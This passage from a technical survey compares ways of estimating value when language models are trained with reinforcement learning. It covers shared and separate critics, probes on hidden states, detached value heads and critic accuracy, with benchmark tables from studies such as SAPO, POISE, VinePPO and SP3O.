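Liang and colleagues ran the most extensive comparison, with three model sizes, two tasks and three runs per setting. Their policies act as agents over many turns. In ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, the agent carries out chores such as heating an apple and putting it on a side table. In WebShop, it searches an online store for a product that matches a request. At each turn, the model writes some reasoning and one command, and the environment responds. The agent receives a reward of up to 10 at the end of the episode.

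SAPO does not add a value head. It reserves two entries in the model's vocabulary, $w^+$ and $w^-$, which the policy can never output. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every entry in its vocabulary before turning the scores into probabilities. SAPO uses the difference between the two reserved logits as its value estimate:

$$V(s_t) = R_{\max}\,\frac{z_{w^+}(s_t) - z_{w^-}(s_t)}{\tau_v} .$$

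$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, here 10, and $\tau_v$ is a scaling constant, which Liang and colleagues set to 1. Each logit is the product of the trunk's internal state and one row of the output layer, so the formula is equivalent to a linear value head whose weights are the difference between two rows. The value loss trains these rows and the entire trunk, which makes SAPO's critic fully shared.

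The model makes two value predictions per turn. Just before it writes its response, the two logits give the state value $V$. SAPO uses the state values to compute one advantage for each turn and applies it to every token of the response. After the response and before the environment replies, the same two logits give an action value $Q$, which estimates the return given that response. The target for $Q$ is the reward for the turn plus the discounted action value of the next turn.

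The action value never enters the advantages. Liang and colleagues added it as an auxiliary task, because training the same two logits at a second point in each turn might also improve the state values. The full loss is

$$L = L_\pi + 0.1\,L_V + 0.1\,L_Q - c_H H ,$$

where $L_\pi$ is the clipped policy loss with a small KL penalty, $L_V$ and $L_Q$ are the two value losses, and $c_H H$ is a bonus for randomness in the policy's choices. The researchers did not tune the two weights of 0.1.

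They compared SAPO with PPO that had a separate critic. Both methods used the same number of rollouts and computed one advantage per turn. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes and the standard deviation across three runs.

| Model | ALFWorld, SAPO | ALFWorld, PPO | WebShop, SAPO | WebShop, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 94.6 ± 1.4 | 93.0 ± 1.1 | 66.0 ± 1.5 | 65.6 ± 2.7 |
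| Qwen2.5, 7B | 96.1 ± 1.1 | 95.8 ± 1.2 | 83.6 ± 1.9 | 82.3 ± 2.2 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 98.7 ± 0.5 | 97.9 ± 2.3 | 84.4 ± 0.8 | 84.8 ± 1.8 |

SAPO had the higher average in five of the six comparisons, but the differences are small enough that they could come from variation between runs. On WebShop's other measure, which gives partial credit for products that meet some of the requirements, PPO scored higher at 1.5 and 14 billion parameters and SAPO at 7 billion. Three runs per method are too few to rule out a true difference of two or three percentage points in either direction. The larger models also solve nearly every ALFWorld task, which limits how much one method can outscore the other.

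### What made the shared critic work in SAPO

Liang and colleagues removed parts of SAPO one at a time and retrained the two smaller models on ALFWorld.

| Version | Success at 1.5B | Success at 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full SAPO | 94.6% | 96.1% |
| No action-value loss | 92.2% | 91.2% |
| One reserved logit instead of two | 89.9% | 92.2% |
| No advantage normalization | 89.1% | 95.5% |
| No scaling of value targets | 80.5% | 85.7% |
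| PPO with a separate critic, for comparison | 93.0% | 95.8% |

Without the action-value loss, SAPO did worse than PPO at both sizes. At 7 billion parameters the gap was 4.6 points, more than variation between runs is likely to explain. The separate critic was apparently trained without this loss, so the main comparison is between a shared critic that had extra training and a separate critic that did not. A separate critic trained with it might do better. The results show that a shared critic with this loss can match ordinary PPO, but they do not establish that sharing does not reduce performance.

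The auxiliary loss probably helps by improving the critic. The correlation between predicted state values and actual returns rose during training and was higher with the action-value loss than without it. Liang and colleagues do not give the same correlation for the separate critic, so their experiment does not show whether sharing raises or lowers value error. Even if they did, a higher correlation would not prove a lower error, because predictions can rise and fall with the returns and still be consistently too high or too low.

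The paper does not explain why two logits work better than one. One possible reason is that token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the policy and the difference between any two logits unchanged, but it would change a value read from a single logit.

Target scaling had the largest effect. Training the logits to predict the full return instead of a tenth of it lowered the success rate by 14.1 points in the smaller model and 10.4 in the larger one. The smaller model's largest drop was on chores that involve two objects, from 87.7% to 45.2%.

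Liang and colleagues suspect that large value predictions require large differences between logits, which disturb the structure the model learned in pretraining and interfere with the policy. The result fits this idea and the calculation that a tenfold increase in rewards can make the value gradient entering the trunk a hundred times as large. But they did not measure interference directly, for instance by comparing the directions of the policy and value gradients.

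The critic might also have become less accurate without scaling. SAPO clips changes in the value prediction at 0.2 per batch, which corresponds to 2 units of reward when the targets are scaled. If the limit stayed at 0.2 without scaling, the prediction could have moved only 0.2 units of reward per batch, and would have needed about 50 of the run's 150 iterations to rise from 0 to 10. Inaccurate advantages could then have hurt the policy even if the value loss had not disturbed the trunk.

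The PPO baseline's results hint at interference. The baseline trained on the same rewards of up to 10 and reached 93.0% and 95.8%, so large rewards do not appear to be a serious problem for a critic with its own network, but the paper does not specify whether the baseline's critic also had scaled targets. Training separate critics with and without scaling would show how much of the loss comes from sharing.

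### Why the results differ

| Study | Weights that both losses trained | Source of the reward | Result of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Whole network | Reward model | Lower reward |
| Santacroce and colleagues | One adapter | Reward model | Worse answers on most datasets |
| *ReFT* | Whole network | Answer checker | Slower start, same final accuracy |
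| *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* | Adapters | Success in a simulator | Similar reward |
| Liang and colleagues | Whole network | Success in a text environment | Similar success rate |

Training adapters instead of the whole network does not explain the pattern, because each approach produced both good and bad results. No study tried both approaches on the same task.

The source of the reward fits the pattern better. Shared critics did worse in both studies that used a reward model and about as well in the three that measured success on a task. This may partly reflect what the researchers measured. GPT-4's grades depend on the overall quality of the text, while a success rate depends only on whether the program, movement or command worked. A shared critic could make a model's writing worse without lowering its score on GSM8K or ALFWorld, and the three newer comparisons do not test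 abilities unrelated to the training task. However, there are only five studies, and the two that used reward models are also the oldest.

The size of the value gradient could matter too, but it cannot explain all the results. The gradient that a well-trained linear value head sends into the trunk grows roughly with the weight of the value loss times the square of the largest target. This product is 5 for *ReFT*, 0.1 for SAPO and 10 for SAPO without target scaling. For J-Hydra-PPO, whose rewards ranged from −1 to 1, it is 0.1 or 3. J-Hydra-PPO did badly even though its product was smaller than that of *ReFT*, where sharing did no lasting harm. The comparison is crude, because the studies also used different learning rates and averaged their losses differently.

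Of these possible causes, only the scale of the targets has been tested in a controlled experiment, in SAPO. None of the studies reports results for several value-loss weights with everything else fixed. The studies also differed in how many value predictions they trained per answer. SAPO trains its value estimate at two positions per turn, in responses of up to 512 tokens, which might disturb the policy less than training it at every token. But *ReFT* trained its shared critic at every token, and it performed as well as a separate one by the end of training.

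A critic that reads the policy's trunk but cannot change it would help distinguish between these explanations. *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) tests this design, although its transformers are not language models. Performance collapsed when both losses trained the shared trunk, but when only the policy's loss did, the shared trunk worked about as well as separate networks. Sharing a trunk is unlikely to explain the collapse by itself, since the design that worked also shared one.

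Some multimodal agents, such as *ADAPT*, train with a blocked value gradient. *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Training with Reinforcement Learning in Synthetic Worlds* (2025) combines a blocked gradient with a KL penalty and a period in which only the critic trains. Its critic makes one prediction per environment step, while the policy loss applies to every token. A full comparison in a language model would test this design against a fully shared critic and a separate critic, using the same starting weights and value targets for all three.

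## Reading value estimates from the policy's internal states

Shared and separate critics both train a trunk to represent value. This would be unnecessary if ordinary training already gave a language model internal states from which a small predictor could estimate value. Researchers test this with probes, which are small predictors fitted to a model's recorded internal states while its weights stay unchanged. A probe accurate enough to replace a critic would provide a learned baseline without a second large network or a value loss that trains the policy's trunk.

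### Predicting success before the answer begins

With right-or-wrong rewards, the value of a prompt before any answer tokens is the policy's success rate on it. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, fitted linear probes to the internal states of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, taken after the question and before the first answer token. Probes fitted on trivia questions predicted which answers would be correct, including on other factual datasets, and did so better than the models' stated confidence.

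A common measure of such probes is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe on the last prompt token reached 0.88 on programming tasks, compared with 0.66 for a predictor that used only the prompt's length.

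Some of this signal is in the question's text. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, ranked math competition problems by predicted success rate. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the probe's ranking had a correlation of 0.64 with the ranking by measured success rate, compared with 0.47 for a predictor based on the question's words and 0.27 for question length.

The probes did worse when the model reasoned for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation fell from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.40 at high effort. The word-based predictor's correlation also fell, from 0.42 to 0.25, so the success rates had probably become harder to predict. The model solved more problems at high effort, which leaves less variation between them, and five answers per problem give only a coarse success rate. Still, a probe limited to the prompt may make a poor baseline for RL on long reasoning.

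### How POISE turns a probe into a baseline

Choi and colleagues built POISE (policy optimization with internal state value estimation), a training method based on a probe that also uses the finished answer.

The policy writes two answers to each prompt. The training program has to run the policy over both answers anyway to compute token probabilities, and during this pass it saves the internal states from one layer. From each answer $y$ to prompt $x$ it builds the probe's input,

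$$\phi(x,y) = [\,h_{\text{prompt}};\; h_{\text{reasoning}};\; u\,].$$

The first part, $h_{\text{prompt}}$, is the average internal state over the last few tokens of the prompt. The second, $h_{\text{reasoning}}$, is the average over the last few tokens of the reasoning. The third, $u$, holds the policy's average entropy over the whole response, over the reasoning and over the final answer. Entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. For Qwen3-4B, the input has 5,123 numbers.

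The probe is a linear regression on these inputs. If the policy has written $K$ answers to a prompt, the target for answer $i$ is the average reward of the others:

$$\hat{V}_{-i}(x) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j .$$

During training $K = 2$, so the probe's inputs come from one answer and its target is the other answer's reward. The probe therefore learns how often the policy solves the prompt, rather than how to grade the answer that supplied its inputs.

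The program refits the probe at every step on the new answers and a buffer of 4,096 recent examples. The buffer holds fewer examples than the probe has inputs, so an ordinary regression could fit it perfectly and still predict badly. Choi and colleagues therefore use ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. The program computes each batch's baselines before it refits the probe, so the batch's rewards can't leak into them. For the first 16 steps there is no probe, and each answer's baseline is the other answer's reward, as in RLOO.

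### Why the baseline comes from the other answer

It would be simpler to compute each answer's baseline from its own internal states, but this would bias the gradient. If $b(x,y)$ depends on the answer, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[(R(x,y)-b(x,y))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[R(x,y) - b(x,y)\big],$$

where the derivative on the right applies only to the policy's probabilities, with the functions $R$ and $b$ held fixed. Training would then maximize the reward minus the predicted reward, which favors answers that make the probe predict failure.

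For example, suppose the policy can write in a confident or a hesitant style, and answers in both styles are right equally often. The probe predicts 0.8 from a confident answer and 0.4 from a hesitant one. A right answer then has an advantage of 0.2 if confident and 0.6 if hesitant, and a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.8 if confident and −0.4 if hesitant. The hesitant style has the higher advantage in both cases, so training would make the policy more hesitant without making it more accurate.

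POISE avoids this with a cross-rollout rule, which computes each answer's baseline from the policy's internal states on the other answer. The policy samples the two answers independently, so the baseline's contribution to the gradient averages to zero.

The rule keeps much of the noise reduction. Suppose the policy solves a prompt half the time, and the probe predicts 0.7 from a right answer and 0.3 from a wrong one. If each answer's baseline is the probe's prediction from the other answer, the average squared advantage is 0.29, compared with 0.25 for a perfect baseline and 0.5 for RLOO with two answers.

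The bias hurt results when Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on math problems. POISE raised the model's average score on seven contests from 25.8 to 50.1. A version that took each answer's baseline from that same answer reached 40.7, even though it needed only one answer per prompt and so could cover twice as many prompts.

### Accuracy compared with a critic as large as the policy

Choi and colleagues compared the probe with critics that started as copies of the policy. They fitted both on 4,096 examples, then compared their predictions on new prompts with the average reward of eight answers to each prompt. The tests covered four models and five datasets: two of math problems and one each of programming, tool use and instruction following. The table shows results averaged over the five datasets.

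| Policy | Critic: average error | Probe: average error | Critic: correlation | Probe: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

The probe had a smaller error than the critic in 16 of the 20 tests and a higher correlation in 18. But the critic processed only the prompt, while the probe also used internal states and entropy from a finished answer. This extra information seems to explain most of the gap. On one of the math datasets, a probe restricted to the prompt had a correlation of 0.57 for Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.68 for the critic and 0.87 for the full probe.

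The critics may also have had too little data. Training billions of parameters on 4,096 examples is difficult, and on the programming data the Qwen3-4B critic's predictions barely correlated with the results (0.06). A critic in a full training run gets far more examples. The comparison therefore shows that a probe can learn from few examples, but not that it would beat a well-trained critic given the same inputs.

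Much of the probe's accuracy doesn't require access to the trunk. Entropy alone, which can be computed from the policy's output probabilities, gave a correlation of 0.78. The reasoning states alone gave 0.82, and the answer's length alone gave 0.49. The choice of layer made little difference to the full probe, which reached 0.81 with states from layer 1 and 0.83 with states from layer 19. But entropy was among the inputs each time, so this comparison is weak evidence about which layers carry information about value.

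A probe could also become outdated as the policy changes. Every 40 training steps, Choi and colleagues sampled eight answers to each validation prompt and compared each prompt's average reward with the probe's prediction. The prediction error and the correlation between the two stayed stable throughout the Qwen3-4B run.

*Hista and Numca* (2026) uses internal states without fitting a probe. Its Hista method estimates a state's value as a weighted average of sampled rewards, with more weight on rollouts whose internal states are similar. Choi and colleagues point out that this requires many answers per prompt, which POISE was meant to avoid.

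### Results in training

The main experiments trained two models on 92,000 prompts from six domains, including math, code and logic puzzles. The table gives average scores on 17 benchmarks. The RLOO and DAPO runs are the ones described earlier, and PPO and POISE used the same number of answers per training step.

| Method | Answers per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | – | 50.16 | 34.79 |
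| RLOO | 2 | 56.42 | 48.32 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.75 | 47.96 |
| PPO with a separate critic | 1 | 57.24 | 49.33 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.10 | 49.92 |

The comparison between POISE and RLOO best isolates the effect of the baseline because both methods sample two answers per prompt and use the same settings. They differ only in the baseline, which is the other answer's reward in RLOO and a prediction from the policy's internal states in POISE. Using the prediction raised the average score by 1.68 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.60 for OLMo-3-7B. POISE also had lower gradient noise than RLOO throughout the Qwen3-4B run, as estimated from the optimizer's running averages. DAPO differs from POISE in more ways, including the number of prompts per step, which affects gradient noise independently of the baseline.

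The PPO critic was a separate network that started as a copy of the policy and predicted a value at every token. POISE's lead over PPO is small and depends on one domain in each model. For Qwen3-4B, POISE scored 22.3 on the two logic benchmarks and PPO scored 13.5. Without those benchmarks, PPO would have led 63.1 to 62.9. For OLMo-3-7B, the two methods tie when the science benchmarks are excluded. The averages don't include a measure of variation between training runs, so neither lead is strong evidence that one method is better.

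A near tie is still notable because POISE doesn't need a critic with billions of trainable parameters. Here it used three probes (for math, code and the other domains), with about 15,000 coefficients in total for Qwen3-4B and 25,000 for OLMo-3-7B. But the PPO runs used $\lambda = 1$, so their critic served only as a baseline. The experiment didn't test whether PPO could do better by bootstrapping from the critic's values, which isn't possible with a probe that predicts one value per prompt.

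In the math-only experiments with Qwen3-4B, Choi and colleagues also varied the probe's inputs.

| Baseline | Answers per prompt | Average on seven math contests |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on entropy | 2 | 46.3 |
| Probe on prompt states | 1 | 47.5 |
| Probe on reasoning states | 2 | 48.7 |
| PPO with a separate critic | 1 | 49.3 |
| Full POISE | 2 | 50.1 |

Entropy predicted success much better than the prompt states did, but the policy trained with the prompt-state probe scored slightly higher. That run needed only one answer per prompt, so each step covered twice as many prompts, which may have made up for the less accurate baseline.

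### Value heads with a blocked gradient

A value head with a stopped gradient resembles a probe that trains throughout the run. The head can predict a value at each step of a task, so it can support bootstrapping.

The navigation system in *ADAPT* uses this design. At each step, the policy chooses to move forward, turn or stop, and a small network, the value head, predicts the value from the trunk's state at the last position of the prompt. The value head trains alone for up to 100 updates before the policy starts to change. This phase ends early if the head's predictions explain more than half the variance of the returns for three updates in a row. The head's learning rate is 100 times that of the policy's adapters, which is safe for the policy because the two share no trainable parameters.

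*ADAPT* gives its value head the number of actions left in the episode, in addition to the policy's internal states. Episodes end after 100 actions, so the same surroundings have a lower value when few actions remain. The policy doesn't receive this number, so its internal states can't supply it. Blocking the value head's gradient from reaching the trunk works only if the policy's states and any added inputs together contain the information needed to estimate value.

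Reinforcement learning raised the system's success rate in the noisiest familiar scenes from 62.9% to 67.4%, so a detached value head can support useful training. *ADAPT* reports no run in which the value loss also trained the trunk, so it does not measure the effect of blocking that gradient.

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Much, Then Where*, tested a detached head on Qwen2.5-7B, using household chores in ALFWorld, online shopping in WebShop and science experiments in the text environment ScienceWorld. Their two-layer head predicts the value just before each action. An action's advantage is the reward it earns plus the change in predicted value, so credit within an episode depends fully on bootstrapping. They replace the first prediction with the episode's baseline so that the advantages in an episode add up to the advantage of the whole episode.

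The head gets unusually good training data. For most episodes, the program restores two intermediate states, lets the policy continue from each four times, and uses the results as the head's targets. This produces about 850 new targets per training step but requires 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment.

| | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of predictions with sampled returns | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
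| Average error | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Success lost without per-action advantages (percentage points) | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.5 |

The correlations could partly reflect differences between easy and hard tasks, which a probe on the prompt could also detect. A stricter test is whether the head correctly identifies which actions helped. Ma and colleagues compared the sign of each advantage with an independent estimate from 16 continuations, using actions from ALFWorld and WebShop. The signs agreed for about 77% of actions in steps 11 to 25 of training and 89% in steps 35 to 49. The trunk's states therefore contained information about progress within an episode that a small head could extract.

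The success rates support this, since removing the per-action advantages lowered them on all three tasks even though every version had the same sampling budget. In single runs, using the head's advantages from the first step instead of after a ten-step warm-up lowered the success rate by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Ma and colleagues did not compare the detached head with a shared or separate critic trained on the same continuations, so how much blocking the gradient hurts performance remains unknown.

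### Values inside an answer

Choi and colleagues train a probe to estimate how hard a prompt is. A standard critic for a language model has to estimate value at every token, which they leave to future work. Even a perfect estimate of a prompt's difficulty would not show which line of a proof contains the mistake.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for changes in value within an answer. They split solutions to math problems into paragraphs and estimated the value at each boundary by sampling completions from there. They then fitted a probe to predict how much each paragraph changed the value. To test it, they had models write four candidates for each next paragraph and kept the one with the highest predicted change. Across three models, this solved an average of 72.3% of the problems, compared with 66.1% when they chose at random.

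The probe's task was easier than a critic's. Xu and colleagues fitted and evaluated it only on paragraphs that changed the value by more than 0.3. A critic also has to recognize paragraphs that barely change the value, because wrongly predicting a change there would add errors to the advantages. Predicting changes between single tokens would be even harder.

Sharing a critic could harm the policy even if a small head could compute the value at every token, because even a perfect shared critic keeps sending noisy gradients into the trunk. Xu and colleagues set the 1% of coordinates most important to their value probe to zero, one layer at a time, in a 7-billion-parameter model. Averaged over four layers, accuracy on math problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, while removing random coordinates had almost no effect. If the policy relies on the same coordinates for reasoning, a noisy value gradient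 could do more damage there. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen coordinates overlap with those that have unusually large activations.

If value can already be read from the policy's internal states, the trunk gains less from training on the value loss, so there is less reason to accept the risk of sharing it. The shared trunk collapsed in *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, but this is weak evidence on this point because those transformers had no language pretraining to supply features for predicting value.

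## Measurements of how accurate separate critics are

A separate critic's errors still affect the policy through the advantages, though not through shared weights. Several research groups have measured these errors by making use of a language model's ability to continue a text from any point.

### The continuation test

The test stops an answer midway and has the policy finish it many times. The average reward of the $K$ continuations,

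$$\hat{V}_{\text{MC}}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R^{(k)},$$

estimates the true value of the unfinished answer, and researchers compare it with the critic's prediction at the same point. The continuations have to come from the policy that the critic is meant to evaluate, because a half-written proof is worth more to a policy that is better at finishing proofs.

With right-or-wrong rewards, the estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{V(1-V)/K}$. At a true value of $V = 0.5$, this is 0.044 for $K = 128$ continuations and 0.031 for $K = 256$. Measuring a single point therefore takes hundreds of generated answers, so researchers usually test a few points in a small set of answers. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, tested 64 answers at 19 points each. They started with 128 continuations per point and added more until the 95% confidence interval extended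 at most 0.04 either side of the estimate or they reached 256. With 256 continuations, the interval for values near 0.5 still extended about 0.06 either side.

A cheaper measure is explained variance, which needs only the one reward that each answer has already earned:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R - V_\phi)}{\text{Var}(R)} .$$

Explained variance equals 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a critic that does no better than a constant prediction. But a high score doesn't show that the critic can judge how well an answer is going as the policy writes it. Suppose the policy solves half the prompts 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that recognizes the prompt and predicts 0.95 or 0.05 at every token explains 81% of the variance, even if it ignores everything the policy writes.

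### What VinePPO found

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) ran an early continuation test of PPO's critic in *VinePPO*. They trained 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath on MATH, a set of competition problems, after an extensive search for good PPO settings. Their critics had an explained variance between 0.7 and 0.9, which usually indicates a well-trained critic. They then ran 256 continuations from each reasoning step and counted the critic's prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the continuations' average reward.

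The critic's accuracy started low and rose to about 65%. It often gave high values to states from which the policy almost always failed, and low values to states from which the policy almost always succeeded. Estimates of the same values from only nine continuations were correct 70% to 90% of the time. An average of nine right-or-wrong rewards can't be within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5, because the closest possible averages are 0.44 and 0.56. Most of the tested states must therefore have had values near 0 or 1, where accurate predictions should be easiest.

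The researchers also tested whether the critic could at least rank possible next steps. They sampled five from the same starting point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did little better than the 20% expected from guessing. The best step is sometimes hard to identify because many steps barely change the chance of success, but the estimates from nine continuations identified it reliably in the same test.

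The critic's error also grew as answers went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic can rely on memorization in early steps, which resemble the training data, while later steps are more varied. The error of estimates from continuations shrank as answers went on, because the outcome becomes more certain near the end.

To test how these errors affected training, the researchers estimated values from nine continuations of each step instead of using a critic, and kept PPO's other settings. A step's advantage was the change in estimated value from before it to after it. This method, VinePPO, reached higher test accuracy than PPO with both models they tried, on MATH and on the easier GSM8K. Each training iteration took up to twice as long for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for the 1.1-billion-parameter one, but VinePPO matched PPO's best MATH accuracy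 in two-thirds of the total time with the larger model and one-third with the smaller one.

The policy's accuracy rose further as the researchers increased the number of continuations per step from one to three to nine, although one continuation already gives an unbiased gradient. This approach needs more compute as steps get longer and more numerous, so it suits short solutions better than the very long reasoning of newer models. This limitation gives researchers a reason to fix the critic instead.

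### Value flattening

Li and colleagues found that the critic's predictions hardly move when the true value jumps within an answer, a systematic error they call value flattening. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on math problems, using $\lambda = 1$ and no KL penalty. The critic had its own learning rate and trained on 20 batches before the policy started to change.

The true value changed by widely varying amounts between neighboring test points, but most of the critic's predicted changes were close to zero, and some went in the wrong direction. The researchers show examples from right and wrong answers and from several stages of training. Over the run, the critic learned to predict which answers would succeed, but not which parts of an answer changed its chance of success. Its average prediction for an answer became better at separating successes from failures, while a smaller share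 of the variation in its predictions came from changes within answers.

The same thing happened outside language, in FrozenLake, a small game where an agent crosses a slippery grid and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal without falling into a hole. The value of each square is the probability of reaching the goal from there, which can be compared with the critic's prediction. As the grid grew and the training settings stayed fixed, the predictions became smoother and less accurate.

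### How the loss penalizes changes in value

At $\lambda = 1$, with a single reward at the end, every token of an answer has the same training target, the final reward $R$. Let $v_t$ be the critic's prediction at token $t$, and $\bar{v}$ its average over the $T$ tokens. Writing $v_t - R$ as $(v_t - \bar{v}) + (\bar{v} - R)$ and squaring gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar{v} - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar{v})^2 + \frac{2(\bar{v}-R)}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar{v}).$$

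The last term is zero because deviations from an average add up to zero. The first term measures how well the average prediction fits the reward. The second is the variance of the predictions within the answer, which is zero only if the predictions are all the same.

For instance, a critic might predict 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 at the three tokens of an answer that earns a reward of 1. The squared errors are 0.36, 0.25 and 0.01, and their average is 0.207. The average prediction is 0.6, so the fit term is 0.16. The deviations from that average are −0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, which gives a variance of 0.047, and the two terms add up to 0.207. A critic that predicted 0.6 at all three tokens would have a loss of 0.16 on this answer.

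The split alone doesn't explain flattening, because critics train on many answers, and the expected loss is still smallest when each prediction equals the true value. Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time, succeeding 90% of the time after a good first step and 10% after a bad one. A critic that predicts 0.5 before the step and then 0.9 or 0.1 has a variance penalty of 0.04 and an average fit term of 0.13, for a total loss of 0.17. A critic that always predicts 0.5 has no variance penalty, but its loss is 0.25.

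The penalty encourages flat predictions when the critic can't yet distinguish good steps from bad ones, because changes in its predictions then add to the variance term without improving the fit. This would explain why flattening gets worse in larger grids, where the critic has more states to distinguish.

### Redundant updates from neighboring tokens

Li and colleagues give a second reason for flattening. Two neighboring states in an answer differ by one token, so the critic's internal states $h_t$ are similar too. For a linear value head, the gradient from token $t$ is $2(v_t - R)\,h_t$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on the head for that token alone changes the prediction at another token $s$ by

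$$\Delta v_s = -2\eta\,(v_t - R)\; h_t \cdot h_s .$$

If the internal states at $s$ and $t$ have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.95, an update at $t$ moves the prediction at $s$ 95% as far as the prediction at $t$. An answer of 8,000 tokens therefore produces thousands of nearly identical updates that all move the predictions toward the same reward. These updates don't teach the critic that the value jumped between two particular tokens.

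The measurements fit this account. Gradients from nearby tokens pointed in similar directions throughout training, and the similarity fell with the distance between them.

### Training the critic at three positions

The proposed remedy, SP3O (sparse proximal policy optimization), applies the value loss at only three positions, after 30%, 60% and 90% of the answer. For answers of at least 6,144 tokens, it adds a fourth position at 95%. The critic still predicts a value at every token, and the rest of PPO stays the same.

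In continuation tests, SP3O's error was 36% lower than PPO's at the 30% mark, 11% lower at 60% and 21% lower at 90%. Before computing these errors, the researchers subtracted each answer's average from both the predictions and the true values, so the figures measure only how well the critic follows changes within an answer.

The policies improved too, as average accuracy on seven math benchmarks and six tests of other reasoning shows.

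| Model | Math, PPO | Math, SP3O | Other reasoning, PPO | Other reasoning, SP3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.60 | 45.57 | 51.95 | 59.28 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.50 | 50.51 | 64.38 | 66.37 |

The table doesn't show how much results varied between training runs, so the gains for the larger model are uncertain. The gains for the smaller model are large, considering that the critic served only as a baseline. At $\lambda = 1$, the average gradient has no bias for a better critic to correct, but a better critic can make the gradient less noisy. It can also affect which tokens PPO clips, since these runs took two policy steps per batch.

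The choice of positions made a large difference for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Where the value loss applies | Average math accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every token (PPO) | 37.60 |
| Three random positions | 36.59 |
| 20%, 50% and 80% | 44.65 |
| 30%, 60% and 90%, plus 95% in long answers | 45.57 |
| 30%, 60% and 90% only | 44.10 |

Removing the extra position in long answers raised the share of the policy's outputs that were repetitive from 1.1% to 18.3%. In another experiment, training at four or eight positions worked about as well as training at three, but training at 16 or 64 did little better than training at every token.

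The failure of random positions suggests that training on fewer tokens is not enough. If the program draws the positions uniformly, the value loss is the same on average as when training on every token, except that long and short answers get equal weight. The variance penalty is then no smaller on average. Li and colleagues take the result as a sign that spacing matters, since random positions can fall close together. Alternatively, the critic may learn better when it always trains at the same stages of an answer. An experiment with random but widely spaced positions could distinguish between the two explanations.

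### Errors from the critic's starting weights

A critic that starts as a copy of the reward model has a different problem. Reward models learn from finished answers, and the training loss uses only the score at the end, so their outputs at earlier positions are untrained. They may give an unfinished proof a low score, as if it were a bad answer.

Suppose finished answers from the policy score 0.8, but the critic starts by predicting 0.1 for all unfinished ones. At $\lambda = 0$, a token that continues the answer gets an advantage near zero, while the end token gets 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Training would push the policy to stop early, even though stopping does not improve the answer. A new value head that predicts values near zero creates the same incentive. The reward model's weights can still be the better starting point because they already contain much of what the critic has to learn. *AlpacaFarm*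 reports that they were better in preliminary runs.

The usual solution is to train the critic before starting to update the policy. Venkatraman and colleagues kept this phase short, but they cite several earlier projects that benefited significantly from longer critic pretraining. These include VC-PPO and VAPO, two 2025 recipes for training with long chains of reasoning.

VAPO also uses different values of $\lambda$ for the critic's targets and the policy's advantages. With $\lambda = 1$ in its targets, the critic learns from the rewards that answers received, so its earlier errors don't carry over into the targets as they did in Ilyas and colleagues' robotics experiments. The policy can use a lower $\lambda$ to reduce noise, and VAPO adjusts it to the length of the answer.

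Venkatraman and colleagues found that lowering $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages from 1 to 0.999888 clearly increased the reward, in two runs per setting on a mixture of reasoning puzzles. At 0.999888, the first token of an 8,192-token answer still gets about 40% of its signal directly from the final reward, compared with practically none at the common value of 0.95. Earlier experiments that compared 1 only with values of 0.95 or less missed this range, so they don't show that all bootstrapping is harmful in language models.

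Evidence on VAPO is mixed. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used VAPO as a baseline, with its length-dependent $\lambda$, wider clipping range and extra loss on correct answers. With Qwen3-4B-Base, VAPO averaged 32.0 on seven math benchmarks, compared with 34.6 for ordinary PPO. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the two methods scored nearly the same. The comparison didn't test value pretraining, which could have helped either method.

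### Learning the changes instead of the values

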